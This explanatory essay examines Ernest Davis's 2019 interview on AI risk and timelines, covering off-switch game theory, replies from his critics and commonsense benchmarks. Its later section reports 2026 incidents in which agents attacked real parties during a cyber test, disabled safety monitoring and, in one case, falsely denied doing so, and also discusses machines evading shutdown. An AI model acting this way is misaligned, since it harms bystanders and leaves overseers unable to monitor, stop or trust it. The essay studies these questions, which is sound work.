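# Ernest Davis's 2019 interview with AI Impacts on AI timelines and AI risk

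## The interview and the dangers Davis ranked first

On 9 August 2019 Ernest Davis, a professor of computer science at New York University, spoke by telephone with Robert Long of AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might arrive and what effects it might have. Long asked whether it is valuable for people to spend significant effort now on reducing the risk from advanced AI. In the transcript, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, Davis answered that this work was "very low priority" compared with the other risks from computer technology. He was much more worried about crime and sabotage by people using computers. He thought there was less than a one in a hundred chance that AI acting on its own would be one of our major problems within two hundred years.

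That answer depends on distinguishing two kinds of harm. *Autonomous AI risk* is the danger that an AI system, acting on its own, will do harm against people's wishes. *Misuse* is harm that people do with AI as a tool, such as fraud, propaganda or cyberattack. Much of the writing Davis was arguing against concerns *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any person at nearly every mental task. *Human-level AI*, a lower threshold, would match people across the whole range of mental abilities, or "across the board", as Davis put it. An *AI timeline* is an estimate of when AI will reach a level like these.

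Davis had spent his career on common sense, which AI researchers define as the everyday knowledge of objects, space, time and people that humans use without noticing, and the ability to reason with it. He had taught at New York University since 1983, and his textbook *Representations of Commonsense Knowledge* appeared in 1990. His curriculum vitae lists long papers on how a box works and how liquids pour. He also helped to organise the Winograd Schema Challenge, a contest in which a program has to use common sense, as people do, to work out what an ambiguous pronoun in a sentence refers to. Many of his writings after 2020 are about language models, the neural networks trained to predict text that underlie ChatGPT and its rivals.

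Long (2019), in *Ernie Davis on the landscape of AI risks*, explained that AI Impacts approached Davis for his expertise and because he had written a critical review of *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In that review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) called the opening chapters the best survey of their material he had seen, but found serious flaws in most of the rest. In August 2019, his own book, *Rebooting AI*, written with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, was due out the next month. In its blurb for the book, Penguin Random House told readers that they would not need to worry about machine overlords if people were wise along the way.

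Bostrom was one of three thinkers whose fears Davis called "misdirected". On Davis's reading, Bostrom expected a human-level machine to become vastly superhuman within a few years, quite possibly within hours or minutes, and saw a serious danger that it would then take over the world to pursue a goal as trivial as making paperclips. Bostrom gave no probability, but Davis took the tone of his book to imply at least one half. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had warned of a similar runaway. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky for years, retells the argument that the jump would be so fast and so concentrated in one place that nobody could do much about it once it had started, so any safety work has to come before. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, feared machines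 that pursue a badly stated goal to the letter, and proposed building them to stay unsure about what people want. Davis, who had written 47 exercises for the AI textbook that Russell co-authored, thought this proposal "too clever by half".

### Dangers and remedies

Davis ranked the dangers only loosely. He told Long that the most urgent current problem was fake news, particularly bots that spread it, but he had no solution. Any rule against such bots raises free speech concerns, and he thought the legal question was hard and "very well worth thinking about". He did not favor a technical fix either. The previous October, he and Marcus had published a *New York Times* article headlined "No, A.I. won't solve the fake news problem".

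Cybercrime and cyberterrorism came up first, along with what Davis called one of his bugaboos, the insecurity of household and industrial devices connected to the internet. His example was an adversary who takes control of all the connected cars and uses them as weapons. The remedy is practical computer security, which he thought had little to do with the AI safety projects then under way. Davis could understand why people break into systems for money, but he was surprised by how many do it out of mischief.

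Davis called autonomous weapons "a pretty urgent problem" that needs political action to keep the weapons under control. He also said that bad human actors in general are a political problem, whatever tools they use, including AI. When Long asked whether he would fund research to make powerful AI safe, Davis said he would put the effort into working out what society wants to do from a legal and regulatory point of view.

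Bad design is the only one of these dangers that doesn't require someone to intend harm. Davis thought that AI systems doing the wrong thing through "sheer inadvertence and incompetent design" was a very large problem. He proposed addressing it with ordinary engineering, by assuming that a system will fail and building it so that the failure does limited damage.

He and Marcus explained what this means in a chapter of *Rebooting AI*, excerpted in The Economist as *Don't trust AI until we build systems that earn trust*. Engineers who expect a lift to carry half a ton make sure that it can carry five. They add backup systems in case the first one breaks, which is why the space shuttle flew with five identical computers and could operate on any one of them. They also keep untested methods out of critical systems, so they would not try out a graduate student's latest algorithm on a power grid.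 Marcus and Davis thought the AI of 2019 fell far short of this standard. Its builders could not guarantee that a system would work within a stated tolerance, as a maker of aircraft parts must, and they tended to treat "works often enough to be useful" as good enough. Marcus and Davis wanted laws and industry standards to make good engineering practice compulsory.

Davis called bad design a very large problem and autonomous AI a very unlikely one, but he and Long did not discuss the apparent overlap between them. An AI that does harm through a design fault, with nobody intending it, looks a lot like autonomous AI risk. Russell's worry, that someone gives a capable machine the wrong goal, is also about a design fault. Davis's two claims are consistent only if design faults stay the size of other engineering failures, like a bridge collapse or a plane crash, and good practice keeps catching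 them as systems grow more capable, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky deny.

### Machines Davis would not build

For two kinds of machine Davis wanted no safety engineering at all, because he thought nobody should make them.

One danger is a robot that can cheaply reproduce itself. Davis said this was not technically feasible in 2019 but might become so, and that building one would be foolish for the same reason that it is foolish to carelessly bring a new species into a country. He reminded Long of Australia's trouble with rabbits. An animal that breeds freely and has no predators becomes a nuisance however unintelligent it is, and so would a self-reproducing machine. Starting from one device, a population that doubled every week would pass a million in twenty weeks.

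Davis took the danger of autonomous, self-replicating machines seriously, but it had little to do with intelligence and nothing to do with machines outwitting people. He pointed out that a superintelligent machine is harder to build, and so harder to copy, than a crude one. The crude machine would survive less well, but that would not matter if it multiplied fast enough.

The other is a machine that anyone has reason to suspect is conscious. Davis objected on moral grounds, because the owners of a conscious machine have to ask whether they may switch it off and what they owe it. He preferred programs that people can go on treating purely as tools. He was speaking for himself, since he and Marcus had almost entirely avoided the question of consciousness in their book. He did not know whether researchers would be wise enough to hold back, and said only, "I would hope so."

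The book is milder than the interview on both points. In the passage The Economist printed, Marcus and Davis allow research on robots that design and build other robots, provided it is done with extreme care and under close supervision. They object to self-aware robots because nobody can predict what self-awareness would lead to, and they do not discuss what people might owe such a machine. In the interview, Davis told Long that research "shouldn't go there at all".

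This is why he described himself as in some ways more conservative than many people in AI safety. As he saw it, they take for granted that self-replicating and self-aware robots will come, and then try to design them safely. He would rather stop before that point. His 2014 review goes further, accepting restrictions that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence. The model was the Asilomar guidelines, the limits that biologists set on their own gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s. Davis added that such limits would not affect actual AI research in the foreseeable future. For someone who shares his caution but expects human-level AI soon, accepting them would mean halting research that is actually under way.

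### The two forecasts

Davis thought there was less than a one in a hundred chance that autonomous AI would be one of our major problems within the next two hundred years. He said he would be surprised if AI reached human level in all areas within fifty years.

Davis's first forecast, a probability of under one in a hundred, applies only to the part of the risk that involves no bad actor, not to AI risk in general. Long had asked how likely advanced AI was to do significant harm without significant extra effort on safety. Davis objected that without more work on AI there would be no risk at all, and doubted that the question was well defined. He then restated it as a scenario in which society closes the safety institutes, forgets about regulation and lets the powerful do as they like. He said AI might well become a significant threat in that case, but he assigned almost all of the probability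 to misuse. He thought it fairly likely that people would use AI destructively and cause serious harm.

When Long brought up the safety teams at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, Davis said that he had not followed their work closely and did not want to criticise it specifically. He assumed that a lot of it was good. His harsh criticism was of the published ideas of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Russell, so the interview is weak evidence about the quality of the technical research that those companies were doing in 2019.

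### The other four interviews

The interview was part of a series in which AI Impacts collected the arguments of people who were relatively optimistic about advanced AI. It also interviewed Hanson and three AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave. Asya Bergal, who ran the project with Long, summarized the results the following spring in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal 2020). She wrote that optimism often came from the belief that human-level AI would develop gradually and that people would fix problems as they found them. She thought all five interviewees seemed to expect progress without a sudden jump.

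Davis fits this description poorly. Bergal's notes support it with quotations and references from the other four, but none from him. He also said nothing to Long about how abruptly human-level AI would arrive. He came closest in the 2014 review, where he disputed Bostrom's reasons for expecting AI to move quickly from human to superhuman intelligence.

Davis wanted safety features in place before the first failure rather than relying on people to fix problems as they arose, and his remarks on hackers and conscious machines show limited trust in people's good sense. Rohin Shah had more confidence in developers. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded three days before the Davis interview, he argued that AI systems would fail in small ways before they failed catastrophically, and that developers would learn from the small failures instead of patching over them. Davis is closer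 to Adam Gleave, who complained in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* that AI researchers chased flashy results and neglected the careful engineering found in aeronautics. Gleave concluded from this that safety research was well worth doing, while Davis argued for standards and regulation.

The people described as optimists also gave very different estimates. Shah guessed, very roughly, that there was a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even with no extra effort from those most concerned about the long-term future. Gleave thought there was about a 10% chance that the safety problem was as hard as MIRI believed, and a 20–30% chance that it would almost certainly be solved by default. Christiano worked on safety at OpenAI (Bergal, 2019, *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*). Shah, who summarised the four conversations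 other than Davis's in a newsletter, reported that Christiano estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, and that a concerted effort could halve the loss.

These figures measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable, but the gap between them is wide. Shah gave extinction about a 10% chance. Davis gave less than a 1% chance to a much milder outcome, that autonomous AI would be one of our major problems, though his estimate covered only the next two centuries.

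Hanson comes nearest to Davis, since he also thought it was the wrong time for a large effort. He thought so because he expected human-level AI to take at least a century and perhaps several, and he compared early safety work to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, traced much of Hanson's disagreement with the safety community to that long timeline. Davis's timeline does not explain his low estimate of the risk in the same way. He would be surprised by human-level AI before 2069, but his estimate covers two hundred years, which leaves another century and a half in which it could arrive, and he never said that it would not. His figure of less than one in a hundred therefore has to come mostly from his belief that the machines would have limited power, that people could switch them off, and that a machine with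 common sense could learn ordinary morality.

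## Why Davis thought autonomous AI would not be a major danger, and the replies

Autonomous AI becomes a major problem only if three barriers all fail: limited power, an off switch and ordinary morality. Davis gave no calculation for his figure, but it doesn't require near-certainty about any one barrier. Someone who was 80% sure that each would hold, and thought they would fail independently, would put the chance of all three failing at 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the barriers always failed together, the chance would be 20%. The risk therefore depends on how strong each barrier is and on whether whatever breaks one tends to break the others.

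### Intelligence and power

In the AI Impacts interview, Davis complained that Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and Russell to some extent, think that "if you're smart enough you get to be God". He asked Long to imagine a genius from 2019 in a Neolithic village. The villagers could still kill this person. He said machines are also limited in what they can do.

His 2014 review has a longer version of the argument. Bostrom had pointed out that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular gain in physical power. Davis answered that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to compare to people as people compare to mice. Davis asked whether it might compare more as an elephant does to a mouse, since an elephant has a far larger brain but doesn't control the lives of mice.

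Davis also doubted that a machine with human intelligence would become superintelligent just by getting faster and bigger. "All that running faster does is to save you time," he wrote. If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, A can still do anything B can do, but it takes ten times as long.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in February 2015 in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. He thought Davis had overstated Bostrom's claims. Bostrom never wrote that intelligence could be infinite or make a machine omnipotent, and he labelled his equations for the growth of intelligence as illustrations. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being all-powerful, and an AI would need only that kind of advantage over humans.

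On speed, Bensinger replied that saving time is exactly the ability that worried Bostrom. Transistors already switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. Bensinger imagined a small community of AI scientists who are no better than human scientists except that they think a million times faster. They would do a little under 115 years of thinking in an hour, about 2,700 years in a day, and about 250,000 years in three months. Davis's slow machine could eventually do the same work, but far too late to matter.

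A much smaller speedup might be enough. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a company with a potion that makes its employees work ten times faster. The writer expects that company to take over the world, unless the potion leaks or a rival buys it.

Bensinger conceded that thinking is not always the slow step. If a discovery requires a huge particle accelerator, the AIs doing the research have to wait for someone to build it, and people can watch and regulate them in the meantime. This is a better argument for Davis than the elephant comparison because, as Bensinger pointed out, the routes to superintelligence, such as raw speed and copying, have little in common with the differences between mammals' brains. How much power an AI gains from thinking faster depends on how much of the work is thought. Faster thinking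 would greatly speed up writing software, which is nearly all thought, but a crop would still take a season to grow.

Bensinger also imagined a time traveller, who goes back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge and technology they want and could conceivably come to dominate. Davis's genius arrives alone and with nothing. Neither closely resembles an AI in a society that already runs on computers, where it might have many copies. The villagers in Davis's example win because they can reach the genius and don't need to keep the genius alive, so the example depends on people being able to shut the machine down.

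### The off switch

Davis told Long that it was "not really all that difficult" to design an AI that people can turn off and that cannot stop them from doing so. The review proposes that the builders put a device inside the robot, out of its reach, that cuts the power when it receives a certain signal, or "if you want something more dramatic, triggers a small grenade". Since people build the robot, they can keep the details from it. Davis also wanted conventional, well-understood programs in charge of power grids and nuclear weapons.

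In the interview he made two exceptions. Stopping a machine may do too much harm, as when it controls a power grid that will not work without it. Malicious people may also deliberately build a machine that nobody can turn off. Davis added that such machines could be dangerous even with very limited intelligence, so he did not consider them a problem specific to superintelligence.

The exception for systems that are costly to stop may cover more than he suggested, because the more useful a system is, the more work people hand over to it and the more they lose by stopping it. The forum post lists this among the ways a capable machine could defeat a manual switch. The machine could behave well until so much infrastructure depends on it that switching it off is unthinkable, or until it has built another AI with the same goals and no switch, which a grenade inside the original robot would not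 stop.

Russell argues that almost any fixed goal gives a machine a reason to do these things. A robot whose only goal is to fetch the coffee will fail if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody has given it an instinct for survival. Davis had asked for an unblockable switch in any machine with a tendency toward self-preservation. If Russell is right, every machine that pursues a fixed goal and is capable enough to plan would need one.

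Russell's remedy is to make the robot uncertain about its goal. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) sets out his three principles: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, explains mathematically why the uncertainty helps. In its game, a robot with a plan can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off.

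Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The human knows which value is correct, but the robot does not.

| The robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| Switch itself off | no plan, no effect | 0 |
| Defer to the human | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Deferring is best because the human lets the good plan through and stops the bad one. If the human presses the switch, the robot learns that the plan was bad, and a robot that aims only at the human's benefit has no reason to stop the human from pressing it. The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

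A robot with a fixed goal is like one that is certain its plan is worth +10. It gains nothing by deferring to the human, and it loses if there is any chance that the human will stop it by mistake. High confidence has a similar effect. Suppose the robot gives the +10 a 95% chance and the −20 a 5% chance. Acting at once is then worth 8.5, and deferring to a perfect human is worth 9.5. But if the human chooses wrongly more than about 9.5% of the time, the robot does better by ignoring the switch. In the original example, the robot would keep deferring until the human was wrong about 43% of the time.

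A machine should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot too uncertain about the human's wishes will defer but be too inefficient to be useful, so designers cannot simply make it as uncertain as possible. The game also assumes that the robot can learn about the human's wishes only from their decision about the switch. If the robot had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

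Davis dismissed this approach without going through the mathematics. He was asking whether engineers can build a switch that a machine cannot block, while Russell was asking whether the machine would have a reason to block it. Davis could accept every theorem and still prefer the grenade, which works whatever the robot believes about human preferences. That is reasonable for a robot in a laboratory, but even a well-hidden switch helps only if people notice that something is wrong and can accept the consequences of pressing it.

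### Common sense and morality

Davis also argued that an AI comparable to a human would need common sense, and that common sense would rule out the disasters in Bostrom's and Russell's examples. Such a machine would realise that there is no point in turning the world into paperclips, or in committing mass murder to fetch the milk. One critic of the review had objected that philosophers have failed to solve ethics in 2,000 years. Davis answered that builders only have to make sure their machines don't do "spectacularly foolish and evil things", which doesn't require the ultimate solution to ethics.

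In the review, Davis called an understanding of contemporary human ethics "one of the easier problems facing AI". Bostrom had stressed how hard it would be to define moral terms in a programming language, and compared this to the difficulty of computer vision. Davis pointed out that Bostrom was already assuming that researchers would solve vision. Bostrom also expected a superintelligence to be a master manipulator, which it could hardly be without a good understanding of what people consider moral. Davis could not see why it would then be technically difficult to get it to follow human morality.

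Davis suggested that an AI's builders choose a collection of admirable people who are now dead and whose biographies the AI has read. They would then tell it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." The people have to be dead because Bostrom would predict that the AI would manipulate living ones. Davis meant the rule as a minimal standard, enough to prevent an AI from exterminating or enslaving people, not as a guide to everyday decisions. He admitted that it would be impossible to use until AI had a very powerful understanding, but said the same was true of all Bostrom's solutions.

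Bensinger replied that an AI could understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. Some readers of the interview made a similar point in 2019 by separating facts from values. Even if "fire is hot" and "killing is bad" both count as common sense, a machine could use "fire is hot" to predict what will happen and give "killing is bad" no weight when it chooses what to do. Knowing what people consider wrong is useful to any AI that deals with them, whatever its own goals are.

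Bensinger didn't accept the comparison with vision either. Researchers can easily tell whether a program is getting better at visual puzzles, but people disagree about ethics, so progress there is harder to measure. Failing at ethics also does not necessarily make a machine less powerful. The makers of a robot that sees badly have to fix it because it bumps into things, but a robot with bad values may work very well.

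Bensinger, using Gandhi as his example, argued that the rule about admirable people has a timing problem. If programmers write the rule before the AI is intelligent, they have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code, and they may get the definitions wrong. If they wait until the AI can interpret the rule for them, they need an earlier safeguard so that they can trust its interpretation.

The forum writer was more favourable to the proposal and wanted it added to the debate. Under the rule, an AI that answers questions might stop answering once it realised that it was giving its operators too much power. But the dead never considered many of the puzzles that a future society may face. The AI might also build a second AI with slightly weaker moral safeguards, which most people would call foolish rather than immoral.

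Davis's argument works well against the worry that a machine will turn the world into paperclips because it has misunderstood its instructions, but much less well against the worry that a machine will understand what people want and still pursue something else. To address the second worry, he needed a method for making machines act on what they understand, and he offered little beyond instructing them to do so.

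Davis was firmer that the machine should not try to improve on human ethics. Bostrom thought it important for a superintelligence to work out a better morality than ours. Davis considered this unnecessary and very dangerous, since the machine might decide, like the King of Brobdingnag in *Gulliver's Travels*, that humans are "odious vermin", and exterminate them in favour of a worthier species. Even if the true theory of morality required this, he wrote, people would be entitled to object. He would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700. But this objection is hard to reconcile with the Neolithic village example. If a superintelligence with the wrong ethics might exterminate humanity, its limited power is not much protection, and a great deal depends on getting its morality right.

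### What would change his mind

Long asked Davis what evidence would change his views. Davis mentioned startling progress in machine understanding, which would shorten his timeline and make the safety problem harder, and people developing dangerous systems uncontrollably. He also mentioned discovering that certain types of AI inherently turn toward the single-minded pursuit of malevolence, or "toward their own purposes". He thought such a discovery wildly unlikely but not unimaginable.

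Several incidents in 2026 bear on that condition. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity challenge for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5, did so in nine of 43 runs. In the most severe case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by someone unconnected to the test. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

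AISI's researchers then replayed the case in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They gave the model more and more information indicating that its target was a real person outside the test. It increasingly answered, when asked directly, that an attack would do real harm, but it still attacked when they let it continue the task. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 trials. Six of the seven models the researchers tested often attacked in situations where, if asked, the models called the attack harmful.

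In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted such an attack in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was far lower for newer Anthropic models: 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two further cases, which OpenAI disclosed in October. Both agents were doing routine coding work and took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

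None of this meets Davis's condition if the condition is taken literally. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was biased towards conclusions that let it finish its assigned task, and they found no sign that it had a purpose of its own. But the robot that kills people to fetch the milk has no purpose of its own either. Davis asked for evidence of machines that turn away from their instructions. Evidence of machines that carry out their instructions too single-mindedly, which is what Russell feared, can therefore support Russell without meeting Davis's condition.

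Davis could reasonably call all of these cases bad design. AISI had given agents a hacking task with open internet access and some safety filters off. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and has since tightened its security. After reviewing similar incidents, Anthropic judged that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to conduct a cyberattack. On this view, the failures were limited and fixable, as good engineering requires, and the newer models' lower attack rates show that the fixes are working.

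Davis's critics can point out that Mythos 5 did what Bensinger had warned of, since it could identify the harm but this did not determine how it acted. The lower attack rates are also hard to interpret. The newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment (whether they reliably act as intended), so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had improved or had recognised the test. When Mythos 5 held back, the main reason it wrote down was practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome. OpenAI's cases arose in ordinary work that involved no hacking task.

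The critics have the stronger argument about morality, because Davis expected that a machine that understood human morality could easily be made to follow it. Davis has the stronger argument about power and shutdown, since no agent in these incidents gained lasting power or kept people from stopping it. But the monitoring cases suggest that the barriers are connected. People need monitoring to know when to use an off switch, and an agent weakened monitoring just by persisting at a routine task. If morality and the off switch always failed together, someone 80% sure of each barrier would put the risk at 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, four times Davis's upper limit.

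## Why he expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years

Davis told AI Impacts that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within fifty years. He thought the AI research of 2019 was unlikely to solve the main problems without "a major turnaround", and that even after the turnaround the solutions would take decades.

He meant research on *deep learning*, which trains many-layered neural networks on data, and especially end-to-end learning, in which one network learns a whole task from input to output. In the turnaround, researchers would engage with the problems of meaning and commonsense knowledge.

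Davis could be right about the date but wrong about the method, for example if deep learning alone reached human level in 2080. He could also be right about the method but see human-level AI arrive sooner than he expected, if the field changed course in 2025 and then needed three decades.

### Three barriers

Davis told Long that nobody knew how to give computers a basic commonsense understanding of the world, or how to represent the meaning of language and of what a computer sees. He also said researchers lacked a good theory of learning. He said little more about these barriers in the interview, but he had written about them at length.

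In their 2015 paper *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, Davis and Marcus asked whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Everyone knows the answers, and people use the same knowledge whenever they read, plan or look around a room.

Davis and Marcus tested how Google Translate handled meaning. German has different verbs for a person who is working and a machine that is working. The program chose correctly for "The electrician is working" and "The telephone is working". When they put a few words between the subject and the verb, as in "The electrician that came to fix the telephone is working", it used the machine verb for the electrician. In another sentence, it used the verb for a person for a telephone on a desk. The program had relied on neighbouring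 words instead of the sense of the sentence. Images pose a similar problem, since anyone who sees a tablecloth in a photograph of a kitchen knows there is a table under it, even though the table is hidden.

A program called NELL had been learning facts from the web since 2010. By June 2015 it had 9,047 examples of amphibians but no poems. Davis and Marcus thought that much of common sense consists of facts that come up very rarely. For example, a robot waiter should not pour wine into a glass with a dead cockroach in it, but few texts mention this. They expected programs that learn from text to improve quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

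### A lost wallet

In *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, a chapter of *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis (2019) show how much a reader has to know to follow a simple story. Their example is a scene from *Farmer Boy*, a children's book by Laura Ingalls Wilder. Nine-year-old Almanzo finds a wallet full of money in the street and asks a Mr. Thompson whether he has lost one. Thompson jumps, slaps a hand to his pocket and shouts that he has, with fifteen hundred dollars in it.

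Wilder does not explain why Thompson slaps his pocket. The reader has to know that people keep wallets in their pockets, and that a hand can feel through cloth whether something is there. The reader also has to know that people can drop things without noticing, and that they hurry to check when they suspect they have lost something valuable. The order of events matters too, because Thompson thinks he has his wallet until Almanzo speaks, then doubts it, and knows it is gone after the slap. Small changes to the story would change these inferences; if Thompson had been robbed at knifepoint, for example, he would not need to check his pocket.

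In November 2018, Marcus and Davis gave the story to a leading question-answering model on the website of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It answered two of four simple questions correctly. Asked who had found the wallet, it named Thompson.

Davis's own field had tried to write such knowledge down. Davis (2017), in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, surveyed the attempt, which goes back to the earliest days of AI. Researchers state everyday facts as sentences in formal logic, and a program derives conclusions from them. This works well for time. Suppose a program knows that Mozart was born earlier than Beethoven and died younger:

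- Mozart's birth < Beethoven's birth
- Mozart's age at death < Beethoven's age at death

Adding the two lines gives Mozart's death < Beethoven's death, so Mozart died first.

Reasoning about other people is much harder. In *The Godfather*, Tom Hagen has the severed head of Jack Woltz's horse put in Woltz's bed. To follow the scene, a viewer has to understand that Hagen foresaw that Woltz would realise Hagen did this to show him he could be killed. As Davis and Marcus admitted, nobody knew how to represent this in logic, let alone how to get a program to reason about it.

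CYC, the largest attempt to write common sense down by hand, began in 1984 with a ten-year plan and was still going three decades later. Its 2012 public version held about two million facts, mostly about which things belong to which categories. Davis and Marcus could not work out how much common sense it contained, and thought it had influenced AI research much less than Wikipedia had. They were equally critical of logic-based research on spatial reasoning, which had produced more than a thousand papers with very little connection to any commonsense problem. Davis's expectation that the work would take decades is therefore consistent with the slow progress in his own field as well as with his doubts about deep learning.

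### The trophy and the suitcase

A *Winograd schema* is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets one sentence right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%.

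The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed these pairs as a test of machine understanding, and Davis wrote most of the first collection in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour. Davis (2011), in *Qualitative Spatial Reasoning in Interpreting Text and Narrative*, then worked out the logic of the trophy sentence. Suppose that "it" meant the suitcase. The sentence would then imply that every larger suitcase would also fail to hold the trophy:

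For every s: Larger(s, Suitcase) ⇒ not FitsIn(Trophy, s)

This is false for any trophy, because some larger suitcase will always hold it. A program that could prove this would choose the trophy over the suitcase. But the proof needs a definition of "larger", and Davis found problems with all four that he tried. For example, a violin case can have more room inside than a trophy takes up and still be the wrong shape for it. He considered such formulas an approximation of an inference that a program must somehow make, and did not claim that the program should work by manipulating them.

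Language models soon solved the sentences without anyone giving them the formulas, as Kocijan, Davis and colleagues recount in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). The contest ran only once, in 2016, and the best of six programs scored 58%. In May 2019, a team led by Kocijan reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences. In June, another team reached 89.0% on a related set, and in November a third reached 90.1% on the standard one. Davis spoke to Long between the last two results. People mostly score between 90% and 96% on such sets.

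Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but failed as a test of common sense. They had wrongly assumed that a machine would need commonsense knowledge for tasks where people use it. The sentences also covered too little, and almost none dealt with what one person believes about another's beliefs. Some colleagues had warned them, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who predicted in 2011 that the challenge would produce clever tricks and no understanding.

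They also doubted that any set of small, uniform questions could test this adequately. They suggested that a better test might ask a program to read a long document and give free-form answers to free-form questions, although such answers are harder to mark.

This is a reasonable reading of the result, but it weakens Davis's forecast. He and his co-authors had thought that a program able to solve the schemas would have a good deal of common sense. He misjudged what that task required, so he could also have misjudged what deep learning could do without a turnaround. The jump from near chance to 90% in three years also doesn't fit the slowing progress that he and Marcus had described.

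### The tests he named in 2019

When Long asked what would count as a huge stride, Davis named a program that could answer the questions in one of his own papers, and one that could read a basic narrative, or watch a film, and answer questions about it. He did not mention Winograd schemas in his answer.

The paper was Davis (2015), in *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People*, and hard for computers, as the full title goes on. He argued that school exams are a poor test for machines because they leave out what everybody knows. His fifty sample questions try to put it back:

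- "Is it possible to fold a watermelon?" This probes whether a program can recognise an impossibility that nobody has bothered to write down.
- A Virginia farmer who died more than 200 years ago owned a dozen horses. Are any of them still alive? The program has to combine a horse's lifespan with the fact that the farmer and his horses were alive at the same time.
- George spills a little bleach into his milk. Can he drink the milk if he is careful not to swallow the bleach? This requires knowing that bleach is poisonous and that mixed liquids are hard to separate.
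- A chemist collects gas in an upside-down beaker full of water. What would happen if the beaker had a hole in its base? The water would run out and air would replace it, which a student can see without knowing any chemistry.

Davis wrote that he would not be very surprised if programs could answer questions like the one about the horses within ten years. His paper offered sample questions rather than a finished test, and because they have been public since 2015, they could have been in a model's training data. PIQA is a larger set of 21,000 similar multiple-choice questions about everyday physical actions and the shapes, materials and uses of objects. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) lists it among several commonsense tests on which models now match or beat people. But these tests consist of the small, uniform questions that Kocijan and colleagues distrusted.

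Leelawat and Griffin's own test comes much closer to what Kocijan and colleagues recommended. It uses eleven cases from a detective board game, averaging 2,900 words each. The player reads an introduction, then visits locations one by one to collect clues, answering the same questions in free text after each step. An AI grader marks every answer from 0 to 3, and it agreed with human markers almost as often as the human markers agreed with each other. Players earn a higher overall score for solving a case completely and early. The texts are not sold in digital form, so the models had probably not seen them.

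OpenAI's o3-pro scored 2.14 and its GPT-5 scored 2.10. The best human player scored 1.80 and the average was 1.43. Only five people played, all computer science students, so the comparison is rough. Leelawat and Griffin put GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of people, with a 95% confidence interval from the 86th to the 100th. The two models they studied most closely did worse relative to people on the longer cases.

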